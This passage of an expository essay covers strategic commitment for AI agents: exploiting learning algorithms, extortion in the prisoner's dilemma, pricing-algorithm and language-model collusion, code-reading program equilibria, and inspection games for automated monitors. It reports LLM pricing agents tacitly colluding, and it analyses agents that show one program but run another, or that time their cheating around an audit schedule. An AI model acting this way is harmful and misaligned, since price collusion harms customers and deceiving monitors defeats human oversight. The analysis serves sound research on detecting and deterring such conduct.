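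Private information makes the learner's problem harder. A buyer's value for an item may change from day to day. Mansour and colleagues found that an agent can exploit such a buyer even if the buyer runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each value, and they propose a stronger standard. Hartline describes an earlier result by Braverman and colleagues in which a seller captures essentially all the gains from trade with a mean-based buyer by varying its auction over time. An AI agent that bids using a mean-based algorithm is vulnerable to the same tactics.

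### Unknown payoffs and several learners

An agent that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to experiment to find out which mixture to play. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), this can take exponentially many rounds against some mean-based learners but only polynomially many against no-swap-regret learners. Mean-based learners are easier to exploit, but they have long memories, so earlier experiments still affect how they respond to the current one. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) cites proofs that the search can fail altogether if the learner is noisy or itself acts strategically.

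Even the basic guarantee can fail when the agent faces more than one learner, because the learners also react to each other. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two learners, one choosing Top or Bottom and the other Left or Right. Each learner gets 1 from Top–Left or Bottom–Right and 0 otherwise. The agent has no choice to make, and gets 0 in those two cases, 1 from Top–Right and −1 from Bottom–Left. The agent averages 0 in any equilibrium between the learners.

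But the learners can cycle through Top–Left, Bottom–Right and Bottom–Left, and the agent then loses a third of a point per round. Each learner earns 2 points every three rounds, as much as its best single action would have earned, so neither has any regret. D'Andrea proved that the agent can still secure a lower amount, which he calls the correlated Stackelberg value. This value assumes that the learners coordinate their moves in whatever stable pattern is worst for the agent.

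### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

So far the agent has played a fixed mixture of moves. It can also follow a fixed rule for reacting to its opponent's moves, which can push an adapting opponent into accepting a poor share. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

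William Press and Freeman Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, showed that one player can fix the relationship between the two players' long-run averages, whatever the other does. Mutual defection pays 1, so call anything above 1 a surplus. Suppose the agent wants three times the opponent's surplus. It can look only at the last round and cooperate with these probabilities:

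| Last round | Agent's surplus minus three times the opponent's | Agent now cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the agent cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The rule works because the agent's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. After a round in which it cooperated, its chance of cooperating drops from 1 to 11/13 or 1/2, a fall of 4/26 or 13/26. After a round in which it defected, the chance rises from 0 by 7/26 or stays at 0. Each change is the number in the middle column divided by 26. In a long game the changes must average zero, so the numbers in that column must average zero too. The agent's average surplus is therefore exactly three times the opponent's.

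If the opponent always cooperates, the agent cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while the opponent averages 1.91. If the opponent cooperates at random half the time, the averages are 2.56 and 1.52, and if it always defects, both get 1. An opponent that adjusts its overall strategy to raise its own average will move towards full cooperation, which raises the agent's surplus above 1 three times as fast as its own.

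Many no-regret learners, however, would not give in to extortion. Whatever move the agent makes in a round, the learner earns at least 1 point more by defecting than by cooperating. A learner that measures regret round by round therefore adds at least 1 point of regret each time it cooperates, so it must almost stop cooperating. Both sides then average about 1 point per round. Extortion works only against an opponent that accounts for how its current moves affect the agent's future moves, or one that compares whole strategies by their long-run results.

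An opponent that understands the agent can resist for a different reason, which is to get better terms. Press and Dyson argued that only a player with a theory of mind, meaning a model of what the other player wants and will do, can do better than give in, and that the game then becomes an ultimatum game. The opponent can defect until the agent offers it more. In the example, the opponent loses 0.91 a round by refusing, and the agent loses 2.73. But this works only if the agent can change its rule, and a program that always extorts can't change its demand any more than the rock with "$9" painted on it can.

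Experiments with people have given mixed results. In *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had participants play against either extortionate programs or generous ones, which bear more of the loss when cooperation breaks down. The extortionate programs beat every human opponent but earned less than the generous programs. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate programs, which reduced their own earnings but reduced the programs' earnings more.

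Wang, Zhou and colleagues found the opposite ranking in *Extortion Can Outperform Generosity in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2016). Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. After some learning, people cooperated about as often with both kinds of program, and more than half of the extortionate programs ended up earning more on average than they would have from mutual cooperation. This may be because people see less point in punishing a machine that can't be shamed or persuaded.

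### Pricing programs as short-term commitments

Every day, each seller in a market wants its rivals to keep their prices up but gains in the short run by undercutting them. A seller that lets a program set its prices is committed to the program's pricing rule until the next update. In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) combine this temporary commitment with the programs' quick reactions to rivals' prices.

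Suppose two sellers, A and B, can each charge a high or a low price, and A's program always charges the low one. B's best price is also low, but B can deploy a program that copies A's latest price. B loses nothing, because both prices stay low while A's program is unchanged. When A's operator next updates its program, B's price will follow A's, so A's best choice is to start with the high price and then copy B's latest price. Both sellers then charge the high price without communicating.

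Lamba and Zhuk find that when there are only two possible prices, the monopoly price is the only equilibrium outcome under two common types of demand. With more prices, both sellers earn more than they would under competition, and at least one eventually earns close to or more than its share of monopoly profit. They assume that programs respond only to the rival's current price, and that operators can work out each other's programs quickly and at almost no cost. They also consider only equilibria in which operators ignore how the present situation arose. Without that restriction, many other outcomes are possible, including price wars.

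Prices can rise when one seller reacts faster than the other, even if neither rewards or punishes the other. Alexander MacKay and Zach Brown developed this argument in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2021). Suppose two sellers have no costs, and the number of units each sells is 12, minus its own price in dollars, plus 0.8 times its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge $10 and earn $100. If instead one changes its price weekly and the other responds every hour with whatever price is then most profitable, the slow seller knows that raising its price will lead the fast seller to raise its price too. The slow seller therefore charges $12.35, and the fast seller responds with $10.94. The slow seller earns $103.76 and the fast one earns $119.71.

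The fast seller's program commits that seller to respond in its own interest, and the slow seller benefits from being predictable. Brown and MacKay's data on allergy drugs sold by large online retailers are partly consistent with this, since retailers that repriced more often tended to charge less than slower ones.

### Punishments that programs learn

Some programs learn to discipline a rival without being programmed to. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each price in each situation and updates those estimates from experience. In their simulated market, two programs each received the previous round's prices. After long trial and error, the programs settled on prices that gave them most of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned.

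The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to the old level over the next several rounds. The program that cut first lost more in the price war than it had gained from its cut. Each program had learned that a low price now leads to low prices later, without forming any belief about the other's intentions. This learning usually took hundreds of thousands of simulated rounds, so sellers probably could not train such programs from scratch in a live market.

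High prices can also come from poor learning. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which programs explored too little to learn that undercutting was profitable. It also describes a study by Hansen and colleagues in which two identical programs always experimented in sync, so neither got data on what happened when only one of them cut its price. Many economists don't count such failures as collusion, which they define as requiring a scheme of rewards and punishments.

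### Near-monopoly prices without a threat

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that neither threats nor poor learning is necessary. In their basic model, two sellers compete for one buyer, who always buys and pays up to 1. Each seller chooses from k evenly spaced prices (1/k, 2/k, ..., 1), where k is at least 20. The seller with the lower price makes the sale, and sellers with equal prices split it. A monopolist would charge 1, while competition in a single round brings prices down to 2/k or less, which is at most 2% of the monopoly price when k is 100.

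The first seller uses any no-regret learner. The second seller picks each price with equal probability every round and never reacts to the first. The learner could charge about half the maximum and win nearly half the time, so it can earn at least 1/5 per round. A price below 1/5 could never earn that much, so the learner must nearly always charge 1/5 or more. The second seller can then win sales at lower prices that are still well above the competitive level. It provably earns at least 6/625, or about 0.01, per round.

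The guarantee covers any plan for the second seller that does at least as well as random pricing. If the second seller averages c per round, it must often charge at least c/2, so the learner could have earned c²/8 by charging c/2 itself. The no-regret property means the learner earns at least about that much. When c is 6/625, this lower bound is only about 0.00001. The constants are small because the proof covers the worst case, and they matter mainly because they don't shrink towards zero as k grows.

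Actual profits are much higher. With very fine price steps, a learner facing uniformly random prices earns p(1 − p) by charging p, so it charges 1/2 and earns 0.25. The second seller wins whenever its price is below 1/2 and earns 0.125. The buyer pays 0.375 on average.

The second seller can do better by choosing the random prices carefully. Suppose it never charges less than v, and its chance of charging more than p is v/p for any p from v up to just below 1. The learner then earns v at every price in that range, and a slight adjustment to the probabilities can make the highest price its best choice. The second seller then undercuts the learner most of the time and earns v × ln(1/v), which is greatest when v is 1/e, or 0.37. Both sellers then earn 0.37, and the buyer pays 0.74, or 2/e, on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same figure by computing the second seller's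 best fixed plan for up to 200 price levels, though they did not prove it holds for every k.

The high prices come from the second seller's steady conduct, just as steady play earned the agent 2.4 in the first example. The second seller sets its prices without reacting to the learner, and the learner maximises its own profit, so neither responds to misbehaviour by the other. If the learner has no swap regret, neither seller can gain much by switching to any other algorithm.

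The result assumes that total demand is fixed, so high prices don't drive buyers away, and that each seller can see the probabilities behind the other's prices. A second version of the model lets the higher-priced seller keep some customers, but the proof requires customers to be quite sensitive to price. If both sellers instead use mean-based no-regret learners, prices fall to the competitive level. The proven upper bound on how long this takes includes the factor k^(3k), which has 79 digits when k is 20, so the theorem gives little indication of how soon customers would benefit.

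### Evidence from petrol stations and language models

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Lamba and Zhuk cite Assad and colleagues' finding that pricing software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since better demand forecasting alone should have raised margins at isolated stations too. Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software from abrupt changes in pricing. Margins alone also can't show whether the programs punished undercutting.

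Language-model agents reach high prices much faster than Q-learning programs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had built. Each agent had a written instruction to maximise long-run profit and a record of recent rounds. The runs lasted only 300 periods (*Who Leads and Who Collects*, 2026).

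*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that prices depended on which of two prompts the agents received. One emphasised long-run profit, and the other added that lower prices can increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, sometimes even above the monopoly price. Neither prompt told the agents to cooperate or retaliate. Agents given the first prompt already understood that lower prices increase sales, so the added sentence seems to have changed their approach without giving them new information. The main findings held for newer models and when the competing agents differed.

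Later studies disagree about whether a mixture of agents would restore competition. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices high, and that most differences between the agents weakened this collusion. Differences in model size could instead strengthen it, with the larger model setting a high price and the smaller one following. *Who Leads and Who Collects* finds that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion. Customers therefore can't rely on differences between sellers' software to keep prices down.

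Telling agents to avoid tacit collusion, without saying how, was more effective. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, this instruction lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to cost and below the price predicted under ordinary competition. An operator can therefore stop the collusion with a one-sentence instruction, but would give up profit by doing so.

### Whether this is collusion

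American courts have generally required an express agreement before holding sellers liable for price fixing. Lamba and Zhuk cite Joseph Harrington's argument that programs that reach high prices without human intervention do not break the usual antitrust rules. Calvano and colleagues' programs would count as colluding under the economists' definition, because they reward high prices and punish low ones, but not necessarily under the legal one. The sellers in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model meet neither definition, and the researchers argue that economists may need to widen theirs to cover them.

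A language-model agent's notes may mention avoiding a price war, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* treats such notes only as descriptions, because a model's stated reasons need not match the process that produced its price. A direct test would be to force one agent to cut its price and see whether the other retaliates, as Calvano and colleagues did.

Hartline and colleagues propose that a regulator avoid the question of intent and check from a seller's data whether its prices have low swap regret. In their model, prices end up competitive if every seller passes. In the example with no threats, the second seller would fail, because it earned 0.37 a round but would have earned nearly 1 by always undercutting the prices the learner actually set. The test would not show why it failed because, as Hartline acknowledges, a seller that deliberately commits to high prices looks the same in the data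 as one that doesn't know what to charge.

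## Making commitments to a program that reads code

A program that reads the agent's code can respond to a commitment before the first move, because it checks what the agent's program will do. It doesn't need a record of past rounds or any belief about the agent's intentions. A learning program, by contrast, responds only after many rounds of steady play.

The standard test case is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Two players who choose their moves separately both defect. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then moves. One such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

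If both players submit this program, both get 3. A player who submits anything else meets a program that defects, and gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. In the ordinary game, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 2 because the other side's move stays the same. Here, switching programs changes what the other program reads, and therefore its move. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits Howard and McAfee with the same program in the 1980s and calls it CliqueBot.

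Reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against either of them. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support in equilibrium any average payoffs the players could produce by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this game, that minimum is 1. Suppose program A always cooperates with program B, B cooperates with A half the time, and both defect against every other program. A averages 1.5 and B averages 4, yet A's owner can't gain by submitting a different program. Two agents that read each other's code may still have to bargain over which equilibrium to play.

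### Why identical code is too strict a test

CliqueBot cooperates with very few programs because it requires an exact copy of its own code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change how it runs, makes the other copy defect. Two firms that independently wrote the same rule in different code would both defect and get 1 each. A builder could give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but someone would have to vet every version in advance.

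A program could also run the other program to see what it does. But if the other program does the same, each run starts another and neither program ever chooses an action.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

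Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Their cooperation follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Under this theorem, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if the system could prove it, then the system can prove the statement.

If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so the statement "both FairBots cooperate" would be true. The proof system can prove this implication from the code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement itself. Both FairBots find that proof and cooperate. The two programs don't have to be identical, so the argument also works for FairBots written in different programming languages.

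Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) confirms with a computer-checked proof that FairBots still cooperate if each searches all proofs up to a large enough length. The paper shows that such a length exists but does not calculate it.

The wording of the rule matters a great deal. Two CupodBots (short for "cooperate unless proof of defection") defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot. This follows from applying the same argument to the statement "both defect". *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) collected surprising results of this kind along with ten open problems, including what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot.

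Duclaux and colleagues used symmetry to solve that problem for their proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof produces another valid proof of the same length, and swapping them throughout FairBot's code produces CupodBot. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves when they meet. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

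They also corrected a mistake about a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other side's defection. The program defects against everyone, although Critch and colleagues had expected it to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. If the program finds a proof of "if this program cooperates, the other defects", it defects, and the statement is true because the program doesn't cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Builders should check what a conditional commitment does before relying on it, even if its wording seems plausible.

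### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, avoids this by adding a test. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot and copies of PrudentBot pass. A program that always cooperates fails, because it would cooperate with the defector too.

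PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party. FairBot and an unconditional cooperator both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so it couldn't distinguish them by checking only how they treat it.

The additional test also needs a slightly stronger proof system. To show that FairBot would defect against a defector, PrudentBot must show that FairBot will not find a proof of the false claim that the defector cooperates. This requires FairBot's proof system to be free of contradictions, which no such system can prove about itself, so PrudentBot uses a system that adds this as an assumption. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with the same length limit on both proofs. Whether it cooperates with FairBot or with its own copies depends on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. If those proofs are too long, it defects against both.

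Barasz and colleagues argue that exploiting a program that always cooperates need not be unfair, using the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, which makes it an unconditional cooperator. The person could cooperate in return by going out and infecting friends, but nobody feels obliged to do that. The virus behaves the same way whatever the person does, so cooperating with it achieves nothing. They add that the answer would change if the virus could predict its host's behaviour or if the person cared about the welfare of viruses.

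The same reasoning applies to a program, except that a program has an operator, who is likely to replace it if it keeps getting 0. PrudentBot's extra 2 points may therefore not last. Another program could also refuse to cooperate with anything that exploits cooperators. For any program, somebody can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else, so, as with the painted rock, no program does best against every opponent.

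### Simulating with a way to stop

Simulation becomes workable if the program sometimes cooperates without first running the other program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program that Oesterheld published in 2019. This program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its move.

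When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but every one has a chance ε of cooperating outright, which ends the chain. With ε at 5%, a chain has 19 nested simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, the program that ran it copies the move, and so on back to the start, so both sides always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, the simulating program still cooperates 5% of the time, so it averages 0.95 instead of 1. The defector averages 1.2, less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

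The table gives each program's average payoff. A reworded copy has the same rule in different code.

| Program | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot (no limit on proof length) | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| CupodBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
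| Simulator, ε = 5% | 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 3 |

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. Each run starts an average of 1.9 more runs, so the total can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Their programs can support any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its guaranteed minimum. They also proved that, without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot support all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's result.

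### When the agent is too complex for its reader

So far, the machine reading the agent's code has had all the computing power it needs. Suppose instead that the agent has far more computing power than the machine. The machine cooperates only if it can show that the agent will. The agent can run the machine's entire procedure, learn its move and then choose a reply. Defecting gets the agent 5 instead of 3 if the machine is going to cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if the machine is going to defect, so the agent defects in both cases.

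The machine can't run the agent's program to the end, but a few lines of the code may be enough to show that the agent works out the machine's move and then picks the best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the machine concludes that the agent will defect, so it defects too, and each gets 1. FairBot, a much simpler program, would have got 3. Decision theorists call this problem "agent simulates predictor". In Chicken, the agent's ability to predict the machine's move makes it the follower. The machine can refuse to yield because the code shows that the agent will make the best reply, which is to yield and get 1.

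An agent can also lose by being too complex for the machine to predict. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of slow FairBots, each needing stronger logical assumptions than the one before. If a program of the same general type as FairBot and PrudentBot defects against unconditional defectors, it fails to reach mutual cooperation with the slowest of them. The slow FairBots would return cooperation, but their opponents can't prove that they would.

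According to causal decision theory, which gives one of several competing answers, the agent makes no mistake by defecting, because the machine's move is already settled when the agent chooses. The machine simply rewards programs that are easy to read. Since an opponent can reward any feature of a program's code, losing to simpler programs in one game doesn't prove that the agent reasons badly.

Logical decision theory evaluates the policy that the machine reads. On that view, the agent should cooperate even after calculating that the machine will cooperate, because a policy of defecting at that point would make the machine defect. This helps only if the machine can verify that the agent will stick to the policy. The agent also has to decide how much to calculate before choosing a policy. It may choose a bad one if it stops too early, but if it calculates for too long, it learns the machine's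 move and has a reason to exploit the machine.

A builder can avoid much of the dispute by keeping the part of the program that decides simple. A short rule at the top could make the program cooperate with a particular kind of machine without running the simulation. The agent could also supply a proof that it will cooperate, since a proof is usually far easier to check than to find.

Simplicity has a drawback if the agent also meets programs that can be exploited. Suppose a share r of counterparties are weak readers and the rest cooperate unconditionally. A complex agent that always makes the best reply gets 1 from the readers and 5 from the others, for an average of 5 − 4r. FairBot, the simpler program, gets 3 from both, so it does better on average when more than half the counterparties are readers.

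### Sharing secrets on conditions

Programs can also share private information conditionally. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. Country 1 offers a split, and the countries go to war if Country 2 rejects it. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong. Country 2 could let in inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which Country 1 could then attack.

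Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 and a war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 has a 20% chance of being strong. It would win a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, so war is worth 0.7 to it in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Country 1 can offer 0.7, which Country 2 always accepts, and keep 0.3. Or it can offer 0.3, which only a weak Country 2 accepts. Country 1 then expects

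0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.58.

It makes the low offer, and war follows whenever Country 2 is strong.

A strong Country 2 would like to prove its strength, but if it would lose 0.3 from the attack on its weak point, letting in the inspectors makes it worse off. Country 1 would raise its offer to 0.7 and then attack, leaving Country 2 with 0.4.

Country 2 can solve the problem with a program that admits the inspectors only if Country 1's program is bound to give a strong opponent 0.8 and not to attack. Country 2 then gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, and Country 1 gets 0.2 instead of the 0.1 it would expect from fighting a strong opponent. Similarly, a buyer's agent might open its accounts to prove that it can't pay more than $65, but only to a shop program that can't use the rest of the data against it.

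Di Giovanni and Clifton proved that such programs can support every efficient outcome that each player prefers to being punished. Disclosure must be conditional because punishment may work only if the punished player remains uncertain about the others' secrets, and a program that discloses to everyone has already revealed its own. Di Giovanni and Clifton adapted Oesterheld's simulation method to prevent two programs from each waiting for the other to disclose. Their result requires disclosures that nobody can fake and, as they noted, more transparency than systems had in 2023.

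### Programs written and read by language models

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to interpret an opponent's code approximately, without a formal proof of what it will do. This gives up FairBot's guarantee against exploitation, so the method's value depends on how accurately the models interpret the code.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well twelve models could predict a program's behavior from its code. The models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names and comments were removed, and 84% when random strings also replaced all the other names in the code. Asking a model to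 reason step by step helped a great deal. It raised the accuracy of Mistral Small, a smaller model, from 40% to 80% on the original code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

Accuracy at this level could be enough to make a commitment worthwhile. Suppose a reader cooperates with programs that it classifies as cooperative, and classifies each program correctly with probability a. A program that cooperates then averages 3a, while one that defects averages 5(1 − a) + a. Cooperating does better on average if a is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 84%, the cooperator averages 2.52 and the defector 1.64. But nobody wrote the 239 programs to fool a reader, and an opponent with something to gain might write one that does.

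Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and results, then wrote a Python program that took the opponent's current code as input and played a ten-round game. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

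The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and all three types generally did best when paired with a cooperative agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and ended up as variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. They examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents still reacted to each other, since a language model acting as judge classed only 9.9% of the later programs as independent of the opponent's earlier code.

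These results are weak evidence that reading code produces cooperation. Each game lasted ten rounds, so the programs could reward and punish each other without reading any code, and the researchers ran no comparison in which the agents couldn't see code. They also used the payoffs to simulate which types of agent would spread through a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

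### Code that does not reveal conduct

The main objection to all these schemes, which Leskelä raised about large neural networks, is that reading an AI agent's code may reveal little about what the agent will do. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that proving anything about a large network's output may be difficult or impossible, and they prefer simulation partly for this reason. But simulation requires access to the network, and its owner may let outsiders only send it questions. Duclaux and colleagues point out that these questions deter misconduct only if the agent can't distinguish the test from the real transaction. A separate device that is simple enough to check, such as a payment module, lets others verify a price cap but not a promise to negotiate in good faith.

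A program that reads its opponent's code may not need complete information to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight hand-written programs, varying how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity a program could remove before moving and how sure it had to be that the opponent deserved cooperation. When programs had to be 80% sure, every equilibrium was mutual defection if they could remove 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that had to be only 50% sure needed to remove at most 14% of the uncertainty, but those that had to be certain needed to remove all of it. The sharp thresholds depend on the answer to the open question about proof lengths, though high transparency sustains cooperation either way. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI agents that are supposed to check each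 other's work could use the same transparency to collude.

A more serious problem is that the agent may be able to show one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues proved that code reading adds nothing if each side can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but makes any move the replacing side likes. The only stable outcomes in which neither side randomises are then those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

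Checks that catch only some dishonest agents can still give an agent reason to be honest. Suppose an agent shows FairBot's code to another FairBot but runs a program that always defects. If the other side detects the switch before moving, it defects and the agent gets 1. Otherwise, the agent gets 5. If the probability of detection is d, switching is worth 5 − 4d on average, compared with 3 for running the code it showed. Honesty is therefore the better choice when the other side would catch more than half of such switches. If detection also brings a penalty of 4, this threshold falls to a quarter.

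## Setting the rules of an automated monitor

An automated monitor checks an agent's conduct and triggers a fixed consequence when that conduct meets a set condition. Suppose an image library lets AI agents download pictures and trusts them to report each day how many they used. A program compares some of the reports with the server logs and suspends any account it catches under-reporting. The agent has nothing to bargain with, because neither promising honest reports nor threatening to use another library would change what the program does.

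*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models used as auditors. Such a model has nothing to gain or lose, so if a client's objection changes its judgment, the objection must have served as information.

The operator, in this case the library, makes the commitment by deciding in advance what to check and how to respond. The commitment works only if the agent or its owner knows about the rule and responds to consequences. An agent that under-reports because of a counting bug will keep doing so, whatever the penalty, until somebody fixes the bug.

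### The inspection game

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Under-reporting gains the agent $10 if the library misses it. If the library catches it, the agent loses that gain and the suspension costs it $40. A check detects 80% of violations. If the library checks a share p of reports, a violation is worth

0.8p × (−40) + (1 − 0.8p) × 10 = 10 − 40p

to the agent, while honest reporting is worth 0. Checking at least 25% of reports therefore removes the incentive to cheat.

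A check costs the library $1, and an undetected violation costs it $20 in lost fees and compensation to photographers. Suppose the agent can't see the checking rate and the library can change it at any time. If the agent were always honest, the library would save money by dropping the checks, and the agent would then do better to cheat. If the agent always cheated, the library would check every report, and the agent would do better to be honest. In equilibrium, the library therefore checks reports at random, and the agent cheats at random.

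The library checks 25% of reports, which leaves the agent indifferent between cheating and honesty. The agent cheats with a probability q that leaves the library indifferent between checking and not checking. Checking costs the library an average of 1 + 0.2 × 20q dollars per report, and not checking costs it 20q dollars. These are equal when q is 1/16, so the library loses an average of $1.25 per report.

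A harsher penalty would not reduce that loss. If a suspension cost the agent $90, the library could check half as often, but the agent would still cheat one time in sixteen, because q depends only on the library's own costs.

### Announcing the checking rate

Now suppose the library commits to checking just over 25% of reports and tells the agent. The agent does best to report honestly every time, so the library pays only for its checks, about $0.25 per report. It checks about as often as before, so the $1 it saves comes from the drop in the agent's violations, from one in sixteen to none. The agent is no worse off, because its expected payoff is 0 in both cases.

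This is known as inspector leadership and goes back to Maschler's (1966) *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*. Maschler assumed that the inspector can announce a randomised strategy in advance. The inspected party has already promised to comply, so it can't openly threaten to break that promise.

An announcement alone is not enough, because once the agent is honest, every check wastes a dollar and the library is always tempted to stop checking. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes a "roulette wheel", a randomising device with verifiable odds that determines whether the inspector inspects. A monitoring program can do the same job, provided the library can't secretly lower the inspection rate.

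Researchers use the same approach in security games, where a defender spreads a limited number of guards or patrols over several targets. According to *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, the usual reason for assuming that the defender can commit is that an attacker can watch the patrols for some time before acting. An agent that deals with the library only once can't observe it this way, so the library has to publish its rate. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) argues that an audit system, like a good cipher, should work even when everyone knows its algorithm.

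*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) found that in one class of these games, the defender should play the same strategy whether it commits first or both sides move at once. Only the attacker's behaviour changes, as in the library's case. In such games, an operator can choose a checking rate without knowing whether agents have seen the announcement.

The agent responds to the rate it believes, however. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) makes this distinction between audits that agents can observe and audits that they have to guess at. If the library checks 25% of reports but the agent thinks the figure is 20%, cheating seems to be worth $2. The agent then cheats every time, and the library loses

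0.25 × (1 + 4) + 0.75 × 20 = $16.25 per report.

Checking 30% of reports would protect the library against a five-point misjudgement and cost only five cents more per report.

### Fixed schedules, quotas and targeted checks

Checking every fourth report also gives a rate of 25%, but an agent that knows the schedule can cheat on the other three. A quota has a similar weakness if the agent can count the checks, a case von Stengel studied. Suppose the library makes exactly one check in four days, a check always detects a violation, and the agent wants to cheat once. By von Stengel's formula, the library should check with probability 1/8 on day 1. If it hasn't yet used its check, it should do so with probability 1/7 on day 2, 1/6 on day 3 and 1 on day 4. The agent stays honest until the library has used its check and then cheats safely. The check comes before the last day with probability 3/8,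 so the agent expects to gain $3.75.

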